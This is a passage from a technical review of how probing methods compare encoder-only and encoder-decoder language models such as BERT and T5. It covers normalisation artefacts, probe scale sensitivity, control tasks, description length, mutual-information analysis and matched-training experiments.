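| T5-large encoder, 64 dimensions | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
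| T5-large encoder, 128 dimensions | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.74 |
| T5-large encoder, no projection | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.49 |

RoBERTa-large reaches 0.77 in its upper layers. T5-large's encoder, projected to 128 dimensions, gets worse through most of the stack, then rises from 0.36 at layer 22 to 0.74 at layer 24. Layer 23 performs about the same as layer 22, so nearly all of the rise happens in the last layer. The T5-efficient models, a later series of T5 variants in many sizes, also score best in their last layer.

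The comparison between the two families depends on which layer is probed. With 128 dimensions for both models, RoBERTa leads T5 by 0.41 at layer 22, but T5 leads by 0.01 at layer 24, the last layer. A researcher who probed only the last layer would call the models equal, while one who stopped at layer 22 would conclude that T5's encoder hardly represents sentence meaning.

The ranking of the families also changes with the task and the loss. Nikolaev and Padó built two probes for entailment, which test whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. The first uses a triplet loss and only has to place a premise closer to its entailment than to its contradiction. On the SNLI dataset, ELECTRA-large leads with this loss at 0.939 accuracy, just ahead of RoBERTa-large at 0.935. The second uses a cosine-similarity loss and must give every entailed pair a positive value and every contradictory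 pair a negative one. With this loss, the decoder-only OPT-30B leads on SNLI at 0.773, ahead of RoBERTa-large at 0.743. On the MNLI dataset, RoBERTa-large leads with the triplet loss and OPT-30B with the cosine loss. On ANLI, a harder dataset, decoder-only models lead with both losses, and the T5-efficient models never beat random guessing. Nikolaev and Padó conclude that no architecture is best for representing sentences in general.

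### Before and after the final normalisation

The jump could mean that T5's last encoder layer assembles the meaning of the sentence for the decoder, but it could also come from how the software stores vectors. Hugging Face's widely used Transformers library can return the vectors from every layer. In release 3.1.0, its T5 code stores the vectors entering each layer as they are. After the last layer, it applies one final normalisation and stores only the normalised result. A user who requests all the states of T5-large's encoder therefore gets 24 sets of un-normalised vectors (the input embeddings and layers 1 to 23) and one normalised set (layer 24).

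Nikolaev and Padó used this library, possibly in a later release. They do not discuss the final normalisation, so the claim that it causes the jump is an inference from the code.

T5's normalisation, as Hugging Face implements it, divides a token's vector by the root mean square of its entries and multiplies each dimension by a learned gain $g_k$:

$$\operatorname{norm}(x)_k=g_k\,\frac{x_k}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_m x_m^2}} .$$

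Normalisation can greatly change the cosine similarity between two vectors. For example, (100, 1, 0) and (100, 0, 1) share a large first dimension but differ in the other two, and their cosine similarity is 0.9999. If the learned gains are (0.01, 1, 1), normalisation shrinks the first dimension to the size of the others and the similarity falls to 0.5. The gains cause the whole change, because dividing by the root mean square changes a vector's length but not its direction.

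Normalisation can even reverse the order of Euclidean distances. A third vector, (103, 1, 0), differs from the first only in the large dimension. Before normalisation, it is 3 units from the first vector, while (100, 0, 1) is only 1.4 units away. After normalisation, the distances are about 0.0005 and 0.024, so the third vector is now much nearer. If the large dimension carries something irrelevant to meaning, such as sentence length or punctuation, a distance-based score will be poor before normalisation and good after it.

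Normalisation handles each token's vector separately, so it cannot add information from the rest of the sentence. If normalising raises a score, the information was already there in a less accessible form. But when the vectors are averaged over tokens without normalisation, the long ones dominate, and no matrix applied afterwards can restore the contribution of the short ones, even though the individual token vectors still contain that information.

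Some of Nikolaev and Padó's results fit this explanation well. T5's score jumps from 0.14 to 0.49 even without a projection, so training the probe cannot be the whole cause. The scores without projection also fall much further through the stack than the projected ones, as one would expect if a few growing dimensions increasingly dominated the distances. Decoder-only models show late jumps as well. GPT-2-large, projected to 16 dimensions, goes from 0.32 at layer 33 to 0.57 at layer 36, and Llama-7B, projected to 8, goes from 0.30 at layer 29 to 0.57 at layer 32. The jump is therefore unlikely to be specific to encoders that feed a decoder.

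GPT-2 also has a final normalisation. In *Last layer hidden state*, a Hugging Face forum question, a user of release 3.1.0 asks whether the last vectors the library returns for GPT-2 come from before or after that normalisation. The names of the returned values evidently do not make this clear.

Normalisation probably explains much of the jump in T5, but the size of the probe clearly matters too. The jump is small with 64 dimensions, from 0.36 to 0.45, and becomes large only with 128. Normalisation alone also does not improve raw distances in every model. In GPT-2-large, Llama-7B and OPT-30B, the scores without projection fall slightly over the same final stretch, for example from 0.43 to 0.36 in Llama-7B.

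The most direct test is to probe the output of T5's layer 24 just before the final normalisation. If the score drops to about 0.36, the normalisation produced the jump, whereas if it stays near 0.74, the last layer did. The reverse test applies the final normalisation to the token vectors of every layer before averaging them. Since the model learned the gains in that normalisation for layer 24, a fairer version passes each layer's vectors through the first normalisation of the layer above, as T5 does before computing attention.

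Comparing more models would help to separate normalisation from architecture, because models of both kinds exist with both placements.

| | Normalises after each sub-layer | Normalises before each sub-layer |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder-only | BERT, RoBERTa | ModernBERT |
| Encoder-decoder | BART | T5, mBART |

If having a decoder causes late jumps, BART should show one. If the final normalisation causes them, ModernBERT should show one and BART should not, provided the researcher stores ModernBERT's last vectors after normalisation, as the T5 code does. Koto and colleagues found no late jump when they probed BART's encoder for discourse relations, which hints that the decoder is not the cause. But they used a different probe on a different task, so the similarity test on BART is still necessary.

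### Which probes depend on scale

A dimension with large values most affects measures that use the vectors directly, such as cosine similarity and Euclidean distance, because they have no trained weights that could compensate for it. This also applies to methods that compare two models by the distances between example vectors within each model.

Differences in scale between dimensions also affect a regularised probe, because its training penalises large weights. If a useful dimension has values around 0.01 and another has values around 100, the useful one needs a much larger weight to have the same effect, which the penalty discourages. The same penalty can therefore be mild for BERT and severe for some dimensions of T5. Standardising each dimension to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on the training data removes most of this problem.

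Short training has a similar effect. Nikolaev and Padó trained $M$ with AdamW, an optimiser that changes each weight by roughly the learning rate at every step, here 0.00001. By default, PyTorch, which they used, gives a layer with 1,024 inputs random initial weights between about −0.03 and 0.03. Reducing one of the larger weights to zero would take around 3,000 steps, and the similarity training stops after ten epochs without improvement. Since the target distances lie between 0 and 1, a probe on long vectors also has to learn to shrink its output before it can learn much else.

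Nikolaev and Padó's results suggest that training stopped too early for some probes. At layer 20, RoBERTa-large scores 0.77 with 128 dimensions but only 0.57 with 256. A matrix with 256 rows can reproduce anything a 128-row matrix does by filling the extra rows with zeros, so the drop cannot reflect a lack of information. The lower score is almost the same as the score without any projection (0.58). Since a large random projection roughly preserves distances, this suggests that $M$ changed little from its random initial values, although overfitting is also possible. The observation that T5 encodes meaning in a higher-dimensional subspace than BERT may therefore be partly due to optimisation.

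The entailment results are a weak check. Nikolaev and Padó report that, on SNLI with the triplet loss, the T5-efficient models perform slightly worse than the others regardless of the layer, which suggests that any last-layer jump is much smaller there than on similarity. SNLI is a far larger dataset, so the probe had more chance to adapt to the scale of each layer, but it is also a different task, so the smaller jump may have another cause.

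A linear classifier depends much less on scale if it reads single tokens, has no penalty and trains until it stops improving. It can absorb a normalisation's gains by multiplying each of its weights by the corresponding $g_k$. It cannot absorb the division by each token's root mean square, but this matters only if vector lengths vary a lot between tokens. Much of the probing literature on parts of speech and syntax uses roughly this type of probe, though often with a fixed number of epochs. Its results are more trustworthy across architectures than distance-based ones.

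A researcher can measure how far one direction dominates before training any probe. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2023), in *The Shape of Learning*, collect the vectors of many tokens at one layer, subtract their mean, and compute

$$\text{anisotropy}=\frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sum_k\sigma_k^2},$$

where $\sigma_1$ is the largest singular value of the resulting matrix. This is the share of all variance that lies along the single strongest direction. It stays fairly even across the layers of encoder-only models such as BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT. In decoder-only models it rises towards the middle layers and falls again.

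The difference Razzhigaev and colleagues report between encoders and decoders could instead be due to the placement of normalisation. Their encoders all normalise after each sub-layer, while GPT-2, Llama-2 and most of their other decoders normalise before it. They list no encoder-decoder models. Running the measurement on BART and T5 would take little compute and would show whether T5's encoder resembles BERT or the decoder-only models.

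### Why learned layer weights mislead

Some probing studies don't probe each layer separately. They give one probe a weighted mixture of all layers and treat the learned weights as evidence of where the information is. Kuznetsov and Gurevych (2020), in *A Matter of Framing*, give the formula for the vector of token $i$:

$$\bar e_i=\gamma\sum_{l=0}^{m}s_l\,e_i^{\,l},\qquad s=\operatorname{softmax}(a),$$

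where $e_i^{\,l}$ is the token's vector at layer $l$, and the probe learns the scale $\gamma$ and the weights $a$ during training.

A layer's contribution to this sum depends on its weight multiplied by the length of its vectors. If one layer's vectors have length 1 and another's have length 10, the two layers contribute equally when their weights are 0.91 and 0.09. Someone who reads only the weights would conclude that the first layer holds ten times as much of the information.

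XLNet is a model of BERT's size that learns to predict words in shuffled orders. Earlier researchers had concluded from learned layer weights that it relies heavily on its input embeddings to tell which expressions refer to the same thing (coreference). In *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place*, Fayyaz, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2021) measured the vectors of 500 tokens and found that those in XLNet's embedding layer are far shorter than those in its other layers. They argue that the large weight on the embedding layer merely compensates for these short vectors. BERT's vectors have a similar length in every layer, so its weights are more reliable, although even small differences in length might affect them.

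T5's learned weights would probably be distorted differently. Without rescaling, its upper layers are likely to have the longest vectors and to need the smallest weights. If the software normalises only the last layer, that layer's weight will not follow the pattern of the layers just below it. A chart of learned weights for BERT and T5 could then make the same information appear to be in different places in the two models. Fayyaz and colleagues suggest normalising the vectors before mixing them, but they prefer to probe each layer separately, which avoids the problem.

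The choice of labels can also change which layers appear to encode a linguistic property. Kuznetsov and Gurevych probed multilingual BERT for semantic roles (who did what to whom) using three annotation schemes applied to the same texts. Their English data has 5 role labels in PropBank, 23 in VerbNet and 189 in FrameNet, and the scheme affected which layers the probe used. A published semantic-role result for BERT therefore can't be compared with one for T5 unless both studies used the same scheme.

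### Control tasks and description length

Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed control tasks to measure how much a probe memorises. If "party" is nearly always a noun, for example, a probe only needs to recognise the word to tag it correctly. For part-of-speech tagging, the control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stays the same wherever the word occurs. Nothing about language predicts these tags, so a probe can only learn them by heart. The selectivity of the probe is

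$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy}_{\text{real task}}-\text{accuracy}_{\text{control task}} .$$

Suppose a probe tags words with 97% accuracy from BERT's vectors and 95% from T5's, and reaches 80% and 70% on a control task that gives each word a random tag. BERT's accuracy is higher, but its selectivity, the difference between real and control accuracy, is 17 points to T5's 25. Part of BERT's lead in accuracy may therefore come from vectors that make individual words easier to tell apart. Subtracting control accuracy matters when two models differ in width or tokenizer. The random tags must be assigned to whole words, or the two tokenizers would create different control tasks.

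Control tasks don't correct for scale. An undertrained probe may do badly on both the real task and the control task, but memorising thousands of arbitrary tags probably takes longer than learning a regular pattern, so slow training could increase selectivity and make a badly scaled layer look unusually good.

Minimum description length probing measures both a probe's final performance and the effort needed to reach it. Fayyaz and colleagues take the method from Voita and Titov (2020), who treat probing as a problem of sending data. A sender and a receiver both have the vectors of $N$ examples, but only the sender has the labels. With $K$ possible labels and no further knowledge, sending each label takes $\log_2 K$ bits. If the vectors predict the labels, the sender can use a probe to encode the labels in fewer bits.

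In the version that Fayyaz and colleagues use, online coding, the sender transmits a small first portion of $t_1$ labels at full price. Both sides then train the same probe on that portion. The sender uses its predictions to encode the next portion, both sides retrain on everything sent so far, and this continues until all $N$ labels have arrived. If $\theta_i$ is the probe after training on the first $t_i$ examples, the total length and the compression are

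$$L=t_1\log_2K-\sum_{i}\log_2 p_{\theta_i}\!\left(y_{t_i+1},\dots,y_{t_{i+1}}\mid x_{t_i+1},\dots,x_{t_{i+1}}\right),\qquad c=\frac{N\log_2K}{L}.$$

Encoding 10,000 labels with 16 possible values takes 40,000 bits without a probe, or 4 bits per label. If a probe reduces this to 10,000 bits, the compression is 4, while a probe that guesses at random gives a compression of 1. Two layers can reach the same final accuracy and still differ in compression, because the probe on one layer may need fewer examples to reach it.

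The choice of measure can change how models rank. On coreference, XLNet has a slightly higher F1 than BERT in Fayyaz and colleagues' results (91.34 to 91.17), but BERT has the higher compression (4.58 to 3.97). The metric isn't the only possible reason, because the F1 comes from a mixture of layers and the compression from the best single layer. ELECTRA has the best compression on all five of their tasks. Its linguistic information lies deeper than BERT's, and XLNet's lies nearer the input. The location of a peak therefore varies considerably even among 12-layer models without a decoder.

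Fayyaz and colleagues argue that description length allows comparison across the layers of different models. That holds for differences in sample size and probe effort, but description length still depends on the scale of the vectors. If T5's un-normalised vectors make the probe learn more slowly, the early portions of the data will take more bits to encode and the compression will fall. Description length may be more affected by this than ordinary accuracy, because slow learning doesn't lower accuracy as long as the probe catches up by the end.

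### Where information emerges

The layer with the highest accuracy need not be the one that did most of the work, because later layers can simply pass information on. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2022), in *Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?*, therefore measure what each layer adds to the one before. In their simplest version the gain at layer $l$ is $\text{Acc}(l)-\text{Acc}(l-1)$. A second version gives the probe both layers together,

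$$\text{gain}_l=\text{Acc}([\,l;\,l-1\,])-\text{Acc}(l-1),$$

so that information lost between the two layers does not count against the later one. The two versions gave similar results.

Kunz and Kuhlmann applied these measures to BERT-base models in seven languages. When the probe had to find the word that another word depends on grammatically, accuracy peaked at layer 6.1 on average, but the largest gain came at layer 2.1, and the first three layers supplied 67% of the total gain. For words whose part of speech was not their most frequent one, average accuracy also peaked at layer 6.1, with the largest gain at layer 1.3. They infer that the features most useful to these probes are surprisingly shallow. Most syntactic information thus becomes available before the middle layers, and statements that BERT "handles syntax in the middle layers" describe where it is easiest to read.

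Gains are informative in a comparison with T5, but they are easily distorted. Applied to Nikolaev and Padó's similarity scores, the simpler measure would give T5-large's last layer a gain of almost 0.4, which would suggest that sentence meaning emerges at that layer. If the final normalisation causes that gain, nothing emerges there. Giving the probe both layers would not help much, because the normalised vectors would still be easier to use.

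Kunz and Kuhlmann also found that results varied between their seven models. For words with a less frequent part of speech, accuracy peaked at layer 4 in the Hebrew model and layer 11 in the German one. These models share an architecture but differ in language, data and some training details. A difference of a few layers between one BERT and one T5 is therefore weak evidence of an architectural effect.

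### Predicting the vectors from the features

All the probes so far predict a property from a vector. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, reverse the direction with what they call an encoding probe. They describe each token by a set of features and use ridge regression, a linear regression with a penalty on large weights, to predict the model's vector from them. The error is the unexplained variance,

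$$UV=\frac{SS_{\text{res}}}{SS_{\text{tot}}}=1-R^2 ,$$

where $SS_{\text{res}}$ is the sum of squared errors and $SS_{\text{tot}}$ the total variation in the vectors. They then remove one group of features, such as syntax, and fit the regression again. The increase in $UV$ shows how much that group explains beyond all the others.

This solves two problems of ordinary probes. First, the contributions of two feature groups share a common scale, unlike accuracies on different properties. Second, because the regression includes word identity and syntax together, it does not attribute to syntax what the word alone predicts. In BERT-base, removing either the lexical features (static word vectors) or the syntactic features raised the unexplained variance, and removing the lexical features raised it more. Shen and colleagues conclude that BERT encodes syntactic information beyond what the words themselves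 account for.

They also found that a property can be easy to decode yet explain almost none of the variance in a model's representations. After they trained the speech model wav2vec2 to identify speakers, a probe could still recover speech sounds from its top layers with non-trivial accuracy, but removing the phonetic features barely changed how well the regression reconstructed those layers. Two encoders could likewise have equal part-of-speech accuracy even though grammar explains very different shares of their variance.

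Of the four main models in the encoding-probe study, only BERT processes text, so applying the probe to T5 would be new. The size and richness of a feature group affect its measured contribution, which makes rankings between groups uncertain. This matters less when a researcher compares how much the same syntactic features explain in BERT and in T5. However, dominant dimensions could again distort the comparison. If one direction holds most of T5's variance and the researcher sums the errors over all dimensions, the result will mainly describe that direction. Computing $R^2$ for each dimension separately, or standardising the vectors first, lets low-variance dimensions influence the result too. The encoding probe is also purely observational, so it can't show that a model uses the features that explain its vectors.

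### A protocol for probing both kinds of model

1. Choose the readout before looking at any scores. Start with the two encoders, pool tokens into whole words or sentences in the same way for both, and report any decoder results separately, together with the text the decoder received.
2. Check in the code whether each stored vector comes from before or after normalisation. For T5, save the last layer in both forms.
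3. Report the average vector length and the share of variance along the strongest direction for every layer. A sharp change between neighbouring layers is a warning about any score that changes at the same place.
4. Run the probe on the raw vectors, on vectors passed through the model's own normalisation, and on standardised vectors. Normalise tokens before averaging them. If the gap between the models changes sign between these versions, don't attribute it to architecture.
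5. Tune the learning rate and the penalty for each model and layer on held-out data, and train until the score stops improving. If a larger linear probe fits its training data worse than a smaller one, the training has failed.
6. Report accuracy, selectivity and compression. Use the same examples, labels and portions for both models, and assign control labels to words.
7. Publish the score at every layer, including the input embeddings, and the gain from each layer to the next. Show the curves by layer number and by relative depth.
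8. Use several random seeds for the probe and, where they exist, several checkpoints of each architecture. Include BART alongside T5, and ModernBERT alongside BERT, so that the placement of normalisation varies within each family. Treat a gap as a candidate for an architectural effect only if it exceeds the spread within the families.

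## Experiments that train both kinds of model on the same data

Even careful probing cannot remove the effect of different training data, so Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) trained their own models for *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*. They trained three identical stacks of transformer layers on the same English text, starting from the same initial weights: one as the encoder of a translation system, one as a masked language model like BERT, and one as a left-to-right language model like GPT. They then compared the vectors that the three stacks produced for the same sentences.

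### One stack, three objectives

Each stack has six layers, eight attention heads and vectors of 512 numbers. Only the translation model has a decoder, and Voita and colleagues analysed only its encoder. The other two models were trained on the English side of the translation data. The main results come from 5.8 million English-German sentence pairs. Voita and colleagues repeated the experiments with other random initialisations and on English-French data, with training sets of up to 38 million pairs. They report that their findings held in all these experiments.

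They started from the information bottleneck, a theory that a network learning to predict an output discards whatever in the input is irrelevant to that output. A left-to-right model uses its top vector for "party" to predict "last", so the vector needs to retain little about the identity of "party" itself. A masked model uses its top vectors to predict the words at their own positions, while the translation encoder's vectors predict no words and only serve as input to the decoder. If the theory is right, the three stacks should keep and discard different information even though they began with identical weights.

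### How much a vector reveals about its word

To test this, Voita and colleagues estimated the mutual information between a token's vector at each layer and the identity of the token. Mutual information measures, in bits, how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It is easy to compute by counting when both things fall into categories, but a vector of 512 numbers almost never occurs twice. Voita and colleagues therefore turned the vectors into categories:

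1. They took the 1,000 most frequent tokens.
2. For each model and each layer, they collected the vectors of 5 million occurrences of these tokens.
3. They sorted the vectors into 10,000 clusters with k-means, which assigns each vector to the nearest of a set of centres, and replaced each vector with the number of its cluster.
4. They used these cluster numbers in place of the vectors to estimate the mutual information.

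For a cluster $c$ and a token $t$, the standard formula is

$$I(C;T)=\sum_{c,t}p(c,t)\,\log_2\frac{p(c,t)}{p(c)\,p(t)} .$$

Suppose the text contained only "is" and "was", equally often. The mutual information would be 1 bit if every cluster held just one of the two words, 0.53 bits if every cluster held a 90–10 mixture, and zero if every cluster held an even mixture.

On unmasked text, information about the current token falls from layer to layer in the left-to-right model, and falls much less in the translation encoder. In the masked model, it falls at first and then recovers in the top two layers. Voita and colleagues call these two phases context encoding and token reconstruction.

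The recovery is possible because a single token's vector can regain information from the other tokens through attention. The layer as a whole still cannot contain information about the input that the layer below lacked.

A second experiment used text corrupted as in BERT's training and covered only the positions where a random word had replaced the original. In "Thank you for inviting me to your party apple week", for example, the input word is "apple" and the correct output is "last". For these positions, the vectors in higher layers carry progressively less information about the input word and more about the output word. In the left-to-right model, information about the current word likewise decreases while information about the next word increases.

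The mutual information estimate shows how strongly word identity organises the vectors, so a drop in it doesn't prove that a model has lost the information. The estimate relies on k-means, which groups vectors by distance. A word's identity can vanish from the clusters while a linear probe could still find it in a few low-variance dimensions. Voita and colleagues acknowledge that mutual information is hard to estimate from samples, and they checked the result another way. They took 1,000 occurrences of each of 100 words, added 9,000 occurrences of words with similar embeddings (such as "are" and "was" for "is"), and measured how often a vector's nearest neighbours belonged to the same word. The curves looked very similar, but nearest neighbours also depend on distance, so this check has the same weakness. A linear probe for word identity at each layer would be a more independent test.

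### Why the masked model recovers the word

The masked model predicts a word directly from its top vectors, so its last layers turn a general description of the context back into a specific word. The translation encoder doesn't have to do this, because the decoder produces the words. Keeping the details of the input in the encoder is also useful, since the decoder needs them to translate the right words. Word position follows this pattern too. It fades in both language models, but in the translation encoder the vectors of a word are still visibly ordered by position at the last layer.

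This explanation is persuasive for masked words, but the first experiment measured visible ones, which the model has no obvious reason to reconstruct. One possible reason is that BERT's training leaves a fifth of the words chosen for prediction without a mask symbol. They make up only 3% of all tokens, but the model cannot tell which visible words it will have to predict, so it may prepare a prediction for all of them. Meng, Krishnan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Deficiency in Masked Language Modeling*, note that this is the only direct training signal on visible words, and cite later work in which training on masks alone did just as well. Repeating the measurement on a model trained that way would show whether the recovery depends on predicting unmasked words during training.

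The results also bear on which layers of BERT and T5 correspond. A masked model's last layers seem to do work that an encoder paired with a decoder doesn't need to do, which fits the earlier hypothesis about T5. Voita and colleagues found the same two-phase pattern in grammar. They used CCG supertags, detailed grammatical categories that record what a word can combine with on its left and right. In the masked model's higher layers, the similarity of vectors depends less on these categories. Someone who probed only the last layer might conclude that the masked model had learned less grammar, when in fact it had only begun to convert its vectors into word predictions. However, these models have six layers and the encoder was trained for translation, so we can't assume that a finding about their top two layers applies to the top four of BERT-base's twelve.

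### The distance between two layers

Voita and colleagues also compared whole layers between models. They could not match dimension 1 of one model with dimension 1 of another, so they used projection-weighted canonical correlation analysis, which Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, had introduced a year earlier. (*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) reviews this measure alongside several alternatives.)

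The input is two matrices, $X_1$ and $X_2$, with one row per dimension and one column per token. The columns have to describe the same tokens in the same order, but the two models may have different widths. After centring each row, ordinary canonical correlation analysis looks for a weighted sum of the rows of each matrix such that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible:

$$\rho^{(1)}=\max_{w,s}\frac{\langle w^{\top}X_1,\;s^{\top}X_2\rangle}{\lVert w^{\top}X_1\rVert\,\lVert s^{\top}X_2\rVert}.$$

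It then finds the next most correlated pair, uncorrelated with the first, and continues until it has as many pairs as the narrower model has dimensions. If one model's vectors are a rotated and stretched copy of the other's, every correlation equals 1.

A plain average of the correlations would treat every pair as equally important. Morcos and colleagues found that many of the directions in a trained network keep changing long after its performance has settled, which suggests that they are noise. They therefore gave more weight to directions that account for more of the original activations. If $h_i$ is the $i$-th weighted sum from the first model, scaled to length 1, and $z_j$ is the $j$-th row of $X_1$, the weights and the distance are

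$$\tilde\alpha_i=\sum_j\lvert\langle h_i,z_j\rangle\rvert,\qquad \alpha_i=\frac{\tilde\alpha_i}{\sum_k\tilde\alpha_k},\qquad d(X_1,X_2)=1-\sum_i\alpha_i\,\rho^{(i)} .$$

For example, if the correlations are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the distance is 0.5 with a plain average and 0.26 with weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.

Stretching a dimension does not change the correlations, so this measure is safer than raw distances for models with different scales. But stretching does change the weights, which depend on the size of the rows in $X_1$, so a dominant dimension in T5 could still influence the result. The weights also come from only one of the two models, so the distance from BERT to T5 can differ from the distance from T5 to BERT. Large differences in scale are less of a worry for the three models of Voita and colleagues, which share an architecture and normalisation scheme.

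Voita and colleagues applied the measure to the tokens of 5,000 sentences, comparing the models layer by layer. They included a baseline that most studies of this kind lack, the distance between two models with the same objective but different random initialisations. Without it, they could not have judged whether a distance of, say, 0.3 was large. Changing the objective moved the vectors much further than changing the initialisation.

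The translation encoder and the masked model were more similar to each other than either was to the left-to-right model. Voita and colleagues suggest two reasons. Each token in the first two models can use the whole sentence, whereas the left-to-right model cannot use later words. Both models also have to represent the current word, either to translate it or to restore it. Having a decoder therefore made less difference than the combined change in attention pattern and prediction target. This supports comparing BERT with T5's encoder before comparing either with GPT.

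### What changes along with the decoder

The design gives both models the same English training text, English vocabulary, encoder shape, initial encoder weights and optimiser, and approximately the same batch size. It is the cleanest published comparison between an encoder with a decoder and one without. But the model with a decoder also differs in its training objective and in several other ways.

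| | Masked model | Translation encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder | None | Six layers |
| Target | 15% of the English tokens | The whole German or French sentence |
| Source of the training signal | The top vectors predict words directly | Gradients arrive through the decoder |
| Input | Partly corrupted | Clean |
| Length of training | 1 million steps | Until convergence |

Voita and colleagues could separate these causes for one of their findings. They measured a word's influence by preventing the other words from attending to it at one layer and recording how much those other words' vectors changed. Rare words had an extreme influence in the first layer of the translation encoder and in every layer of the left-to-right model, but not in the lower layers of the masked model. Voita and colleagues suspected that the masked model's corrupted input caused this difference, rather than its architecture,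 because a model whose input often contains random words should learn not to rely on any single word too early. They retrained the translation and left-to-right models with 10% of the input tokens replaced at random, and the extreme influence disappeared. T5 and BART are also trained on corrupted text, so they may not differ from BERT in this way.

Voita and colleagues trained two of the four models needed to separate the effect of the decoder from the effect of the training objective in general. The full set would include a model with a decoder and a model without one for each objective, masked-word prediction and translation.

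Meng and colleagues built a masked model with a decoder, called MAE-LM. Its encoder receives only the visible words. A shallow decoder then takes the encoder's output, with a mask vector inserted at each gap, and predicts the missing words. The researchers discard the decoder after pre-training. Unlike T5's decoder, MAE-LM's has bidirectional attention and fills all gaps at once. A design closer to T5 would use span corruption with every span exactly one token long. The model would then predict nearly the same words as under BERT's objective, but a decoder would generate them.

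Translation without a decoder is much harder. A bidirectional stack produces one vector per input token, while a translation can have a different length and word order. One could join a sentence to its translation and mask words in both, but then the input would contain most of the translation instead of the model generating it. A single left-to-right stack can generate a sentence and then its translation. Li, Ji and colleagues (2024) trained one such model in *A Comparison of Language Modeling and Translation as Multilingual Pretraining Objectives*. This design removes the separate decoder, but it also loses bidirectional attention.

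| | No decoder | Decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Masked words | Voita and colleagues' masked model; BERT | MAE-LM, or T5's objective with one-token spans |
| Translation | No exact equivalent; Li and colleagues' left-to-right model comes nearest | Voita and colleagues' translation model |

Meng and colleagues kept mask symbols out of the encoder because they concluded that RoBERTa-base reserves some dimensions for these symbols, which leaves fewer for real words. They ran 5 million tokens through the model with and without masks and measured the effective rank of the vectors, which is the number of directions needed to capture 90% of the variance. This is the smallest $k$ for which $\sum_{i\le k}\sigma_i^2$ reaches 90% of $\sum_i\sigma_i^2$, where the $\sigma_i$ are singular values in descending order. The effective rank was lower without masks, and the gap was larger in deeper layers.

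They also argue theoretically that the vectors of masks cannot stay within the space that real words occupy. These vectors start out almost identical and have to become varied enough to predict any word. If they stayed within that space, repeated self-attention would push them all towards a single direction, preventing them from becoming that varied. The proof leaves out feed-forward layers and residual connections, so the measurement on RoBERTa is the stronger evidence.

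Probing studies normally use text without masks, so some dimensions in an encoder-only model's upper layers may be nearly unused when a probe reads them. MAE-LM beat ordinary masked models on GLUE and SQuAD, which suggests that moving prediction into a decoder can improve an encoder even when the target stays the same. But MAE-LM changes both where prediction happens and whether the encoder ever sees a mask. Running the mutual information estimate on its encoder would be a useful next step. If information about word identity still recovered near the top layers, a decoder alone would not be enough to remove the reconstruction phase.

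### Five models with shared data

Li and colleagues come closest to filling in the table with trained models. They trained two encoder-decoder models based on BART, one on denoising and one on translation, and three single-stack models: a masked one, a left-to-right one, and the one that writes a sentence followed by its translation. All five learned from the same United Nations documents and film subtitles in six languages, with the same tokenizer, width and number of updates. Li and colleagues then trained classifiers on the frozen vectors and, separately, fine-tuned the whole models. The table gives the models' accuracies for English.

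| Task | Frozen: translation, decoder | Frozen: denoising, decoder | Frozen: masked, no decoder | Fine-tuned: translation, decoder | Fine-tuned: denoising, decoder | Fine-tuned: masked, no decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 46.7 | 42.9 | 34.3 | 54.8 | 52.3 | 55.2 |
| Named entities | 89.5 | 82.7 | 78.8 | 93.5 | 91.1 | 93.3 |
| Part of speech | 92.2 | 78.9 | 37.9 | 96.0 | 92.4 | 96.0 |
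| Entailment | 60.5 | 48.6 | 45.6 | 62.0 | 57.8 | 59.4 |

The two encoder-decoder models differ only in their training objective, and the one trained on translation does better on every task in all six languages, whether the models are frozen or fine-tuned. So the objective can change an encoder substantially even when the architecture stays the same.

Comparing the denoising model, which has a decoder, with the masked model, which does not, comes closer to testing architecture, but the result depends on the method. With frozen vectors, the model with a decoder scores higher on all four English tasks, by 41 points on part of speech. After fine-tuning, the masked model scores higher on all four. Li and colleagues warn that the encoder-decoder vectors could appear good only because training was limited.

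The masked model's score of 38% on part of speech, with its weights frozen, supports that warning. Giving each English word its most frequent tag usually gets well over 80% right, and masked models tend to recover word identity in their top layers. The low score therefore looks more like a probe that failed to learn than a model that ignores grammar. Li and colleagues trained every probe for ten epochs with one fixed learning rate, which is risky when the scale of the vectors varies between models. They also read the masked model at its last layer, just before word prediction, and the encoder-decoder models at the top of the encoder. Probing every layer, with a learning rate tuned for each, would show how much of the 41-point gap remains. Li and colleagues also pre-trained each model only once, so the gap can't be compared with the variation between random seeds.

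### Encoders taken out of encoder-decoder models

In *What happened to BERT & T5?*, Tay claims, based on practical experience, that an extracted encoder performs about as well as BERT. Soltan, Lu and colleagues (2023) tested this idea on matched models at Amazon in *Recipes for Sequential Pre-training of Multilingual Encoder and Seq2Seq Models*.

Soltan and colleagues trained a masked encoder and a BART-style model whose encoder has the same size, with 12 layers and a width of 1,024. They trained both on Wikipedia and web text in 12 languages, using batches of a million tokens and 500,000 updates. Both models normalise before each sub-layer, which removes a confound that affects comparisons of BERT with T5. The BART-style model learned to reconstruct the full original text from input with 15% of the tokens removed in spans. The researchers then removed its decoder, fine-tuned both encoders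 on English data, and tested them in English and other languages. They also gave the extracted encoder another 100,000 updates of masked training.

| Task | English: masked | English: extracted | English: extracted, then masked training | Other languages: masked | Other languages: extracted | Other languages: extracted, then masked training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 84.5 | 83.9 | 80.3 | 75.8 | 74.7 | 69.0 |
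| Intent of a request | 97.8 | 96.8 | 97.2 | 87.2 | 86.2 | 83.9 |
| Details of a request, word by word | 95.7 | 92.5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| Named entities | 83.0 | 76.6 | 79.9 | 61.1 | 52.1 | 47.5 |
| Part of speech | 95.8 | 94.3 | 95.1 | 73.5 | 61.5 | 60.7 |

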